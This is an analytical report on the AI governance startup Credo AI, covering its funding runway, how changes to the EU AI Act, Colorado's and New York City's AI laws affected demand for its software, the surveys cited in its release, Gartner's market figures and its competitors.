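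Other research on AI governance has a similar limitation. The Datatech Times' *GICP study links AI governance to credit sector outcomes* (2026) describes a finding that well-governed credit organisations were nearly three times as likely as those with minimal governance to report a high impact from AI. The organisations assessed their own results, and the finding does not measure how many borrowers they treated unfairly. It also does not concern governance software in particular. Well-run organisations may be better at both governance and AI, without one causing the other.

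A convincing study would compare similar companies with and without such software, counting wrongful rejections, data leaks and other failures before and after adoption. This would be difficult because careful companies are more likely to buy the software and might have fewer failures anyway. The software might also make a company look worse at first, because monitoring its AI systems would reveal problems it used to miss. None of the ratings, testimonials or figures above comes from such a comparison. The case that Credo AI's software prevents harm rests on the reasonable but untested argument that companies handle risks better when they can see them.

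### Financing since 2024

Credo AI does not appear to have raised more money or been acquired since the July 2024 round, which Raising.fi still listed as its latest in June 2026. The company was still active in the autumn of 2026, with its annual customer conference scheduled for 22 October in New York and Microsoft as a partner, according to Credo AI's *The AI Trust Summit 2026*.

Two years without a new round is not necessarily a bad sign. As a rough assumption, each employee might cost $200,000 a year in salary and other expenses. A company with 52 employees and $3.7 million of revenue would then lose about $6.7 million a year, and $21 million would last a little over three years, until autumn 2027. With 80 employees and the same revenue, the money would have run out in spring 2026. So if Credo AI has raised nothing since, it has probably either increased its revenue or kept its team fairly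 small.

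## Whether regulation created the expected demand

Credo AI and its investors expected new laws to bring the company customers. Scott Frederick of Sands Capital thought there were too many rules for a company to follow alone, and told Bloomberg that a company using AI would need a platform that "understands this regulatory lattice". In Credo AI's release, Singh said companies felt unequipped to deal with fears about safety and "a growing laundry list of emerging rules".

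Differences between AI rules give companies a good reason to buy compliance software. Each rule has its own definitions, deadlines and paperwork, so a bank that hires in New York, Denver and Frankfurt can't write one report for all three. Without software, hundreds of companies would pay lawyers to read the same laws. Credo AI can read them once and sell its analysis to all of those companies, which have a reason to keep subscribing because the rules keep changing. Companies also have to track rules that are postponed or weakened, but they will pay for help with that only if enough duties remain.

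Credo AI named four rules in the release:

| Rule | July 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Days from entering into force, with most high-risk duties due in August 2026 | The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | In force | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Signed, but not yet in effect | Colorado replaced it with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027 |
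| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | Still in force |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act was probably the most important regulation for Credo AI, which had made it one of two priorities for the funding. If the bank in the earlier example uses a hiring tool but did not develop it, the Act's high-risk rules require the bank to follow the supplier's instructions, have competent people oversee the tool, keep its logs and inform applicants. The tool's developer has heavier duties, including a risk management system and detailed technical documentation. A governance platform is well suited to this work.

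These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). For AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Cooley advises companies to keep preparing.

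Credo AI may lose more than 16 months of demand because of the postponement. Hiring tools on the EU market before December 2027 fall under the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A bank that keeps such a tool unchanged may therefore not need to meet those duties even in 2028.

One of the amendments could make Credo AI's software more useful because it eases the legal limits on using the personal data needed for bias tests. The original Act gave developers of high-risk systems a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, and the EU has now extended that legal basis to other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and Orrick notes that the change does not require anyone to test for bias.

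Other parts of the Act already apply. The EU has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, and developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. But the duties for general-purpose models fall mostly on AI laboratories, which are not Credo AI's main customers, and a chatbot notice takes much less work than a risk management system.

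### Biden's executive order

The order, which Biden signed in October 2023, mainly gave instructions to federal agencies and would have required almost nothing of the bank. Its best-known requirement for companies was that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Bloomberg named the order alongside the EU AI Act as a reason major companies wanted help with compliance, but few of those companies had direct duties under the order.

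Biden's executive order on AI mattered more for the federal clients that Booz Allen hoped to reach with Policy Packs. Under the White House guidance that followed the order, agencies had to list their uses of AI and manage the riskier ones. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but his administration's own guidance of April 2025 still required the lists, along with safeguards for high-impact uses. Credo AI therefore probably lost less business from the revocation than it might seem.

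### Colorado's two laws

Credo AI described Colorado's SB 24-205 as "comprehensive AI safety legislation", though the law's main purpose was to prevent discrimination. The bank would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment of its hiring tool, and would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the tool from discriminating. Credo AI's software was built for similar tasks.

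Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the law with doubts and said its "complex compliance regime" needed amending. Companies lobbied against it, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block it. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original law was due to start, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops the risk management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

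Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) sets out what the bank must do instead. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it rejects one, it must explain the decision and the tool's part in it within 30 days. The applicant can then have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The bank must also keep compliance records for three years.

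The bank still needs to know which of its tools influence such decisions, so an inventory remains useful. But it can write the notices without a governance platform. Companies also have less reason to buy software in advance, because the state will usually give those that break the law 60 days to fix the problem before it takes action. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though as of May 2026, xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

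### New York City's Local Law 144

Of the four rules, only Local Law 144 was in force in July 2024 and still applies in much the same form. An employer must publish the yearly bias audit and notify candidates that it uses such a tool, but the law doesn't require any particular audit result. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' rates as a sign of discrimination, but the bank in the earlier example could publish its ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. It might then face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

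Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found audit reports for 18 and notices for 13. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies after hundreds of hours of searching up to November 2024.

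The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only when a tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion based on other factors. Two banks can use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much weight they give its scores. Outsiders can't see that weight, so Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The definition is bad for Credo AI's sales because a bank can avoid the law's requirements by giving the tool less weight, without buying anything.

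The city's enforcement was also poor. New York State's Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department.

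The fine is up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. That is far more than a bias audit is likely to cost, but it is a weak deterrent if the city rarely checks for violations. Employers also have a reason to avoid audits, because publishing bad results could help someone sue them for discrimination.

Enforcement may be getting stricter. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. If the city starts fining employers, Local Law 144 could bring Credo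 AI more business than in the law's first three years.

### Demand that did not depend on the four rules

Companies might have bought governance software even without regulation. Singh told Bloomberg that generative AI had made companies stop and ask how to "get this right", a reason that had little to do with law. She also said that more customers had recently been approaching Credo AI, most of them among the world's largest companies.

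Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). California has new privacy rules that let people opt out of some automated decisions, and PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an increasingly complex set of rules for employers there. Frederick was right that the rules would multiply. But many of the new ones are narrow, so a company may have less work to do under each, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still called enacted AI legislation "limited in number and reach".

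Voluntary standards are a steadier source of demand, since a legislature can't postpone them. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) recommends choosing platforms that support ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework for managing AI risk, as well as the EU AI Act. A company might adopt a voluntary standard because a large customer asks for it, or because its directors want a recognised way to show that they were careful.

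AI agents give companies another reason to buy governance software. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that companies were using AI in more parts of their business, and that the tools now included agents. An agent that can move money or change customer records needs supervision whether or not a law requires it. Gartner also argues that occasional audits are not enough for systems that make decisions by themselves. This may be the best argument for Credo AI's future, but its investors made a different one in 2024.

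These causes are hard to separate from regulation because a law can create demand before it takes effect. A bank that bought the software in 2025 to prepare for the August 2026 deadline would already have paid when the EU postponed it. The delay would start to matter when the bank decided whether to renew. Credo AI has not published renewal rates, and neither it nor its investors have said how many customers bought the software because of a particular law.

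### The surveys in the release

Credo AI cited two surveys to show that companies and the public were worried about AI. One finding, which it attributed to KPMG, was that about 75 percent of consumers were concerned about AI's potential risks. The University of Queensland's *Most Australians don't trust AI in the workplace* reports the same figure from a 2023 global study and notes that the survey took place before ChatGPT was released, so it was rather old evidence for an announcement about generative AI. The concern does not seem to have faded, though. UNLEASH (2025) reported that KPMG's later study with the University of Melbourne put the figure at 79 percent. Neither figure is much of a guide to whether companies will buy software.

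Credo AI misreported the second survey. It wrote that 63 percent of organisations saw generative AI as a top priority, yet 91 percent felt "ill-prepared" to handle it responsibly. In the source, McKinsey's *Implementing generative AI with speed and safety*, the 91 percent are those who did not feel "very prepared", which would include anyone who felt fairly well prepared. The survey may well have found many badly prepared companies, but this figure doesn't show how many.

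McKinsey also wrote that the 91 percent applied to "these respondents", which could mean everyone in the survey or only the 63 percent who gave generative AI a high priority. If it meant only the 63 percent, the figure would equal about 57 percent of the whole sample. The quick survey covered just over 100 organisations, so roughly six to ten felt very prepared. McKinsey sells advice on AI risk and was already Credo AI's partner by the time of the release.

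### Gartner's two market figures

Gartner published two estimates in 2026 that do not match. In February, it expected spending on "AI governance" to reach $492 million that year and pass $1 billion by 2030. In August, Gartner (2026) estimated 2026 spending on "AI governance platforms" at $275 million, up 77 percent from 2025, and forecast $462 million for 2027.

The two figures may count different things. The August figure covers one segment of a larger market for securing AI, and Gartner lists security for AI applications, control of how staff use AI, and gateways for AI traffic separately. The February figure might include some of those products, or consulting and other services, but Gartner did not define it. The text around the February figure is mostly about governance platforms, which makes the difference harder to explain. Gartner could also have lowered its estimate, but it does not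 mention the February figure in the August release.

The growth rates also differ. Growing from $492 million to $1 billion in four years works out to about 19 percent a year, while the August forecast is for platforms to grow 68 percent in 2027 alone. The August figures are probably the better guide to Credo AI's market because they cover the product it sells specifically and show how it fits with other segments. They imply that worldwide spending on such platforms was only about $155 million in 2025.

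In February, Gartner presented regulation as the main driver of the market. By August, after the changes in Colorado and the EU, it mostly cited cyberattacks and the spread of AI agents, though the August release covers security products as well as governance. If the 77 percent growth figure is roughly right, the market grew quickly in the same year that two of Credo AI's four rules lost much of their force, which is some evidence that demand did not depend on those two rules. But these figures are forecasts, and the market might have grown even faster if the rules had taken effect on time.

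### Competitors

A growing market may not help a small company. Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in AI governance platforms, because this software often builds on data and compliance systems that they already sell. They can add their own AI features or integrate a specialist's product, as IBM did with Credo AI's Policy Packs. Gartner sees many new startups, by contrast, in the market for controlling how staff use AI.

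AuditBoard, which sells software for audits, risk and compliance, bought FairNow, a startup with an AI governance platform much like Credo AI's. AuditBoard's customers can now get AI governance software from a supplier they already use. Gartner expects more such consolidation and warns buyers that a startup's product may not survive an acquisition. That risk gives cautious buyers, such as banks, a reason to choose an established vendor like IBM.

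There is still room for a specialist such as Credo AI, because large companies do not seem to be settling on a single system for governance, risk and compliance. Gartner expects them to use an average of ten such products by 2028, up from eight in 2025, and argues that the older products can't handle risks specific to AI.

Two other startups have raised more money than Credo AI did in 2024, but their products are different. Fiddler, which raised $30 million, monitors AI models and agents while they run, and its customers are often the engineers who build them. Credo AI started with policies and evidence and later moved towards monitoring, so it increasingly overlaps with Fiddler.

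Norm Ai raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion, about 12 times Credo AI's 2024 valuation. It turns laws and company policies into AI agents that check whether, for instance, a financial firm's marketing material follows the rules. Its agents cover rules of all kinds, not just the rules about AI that Credo AI helps companies follow. Many are long-standing financial regulations that companies already spend heavily to follow, so Norm Ai depends much less on when new AI laws take effect.
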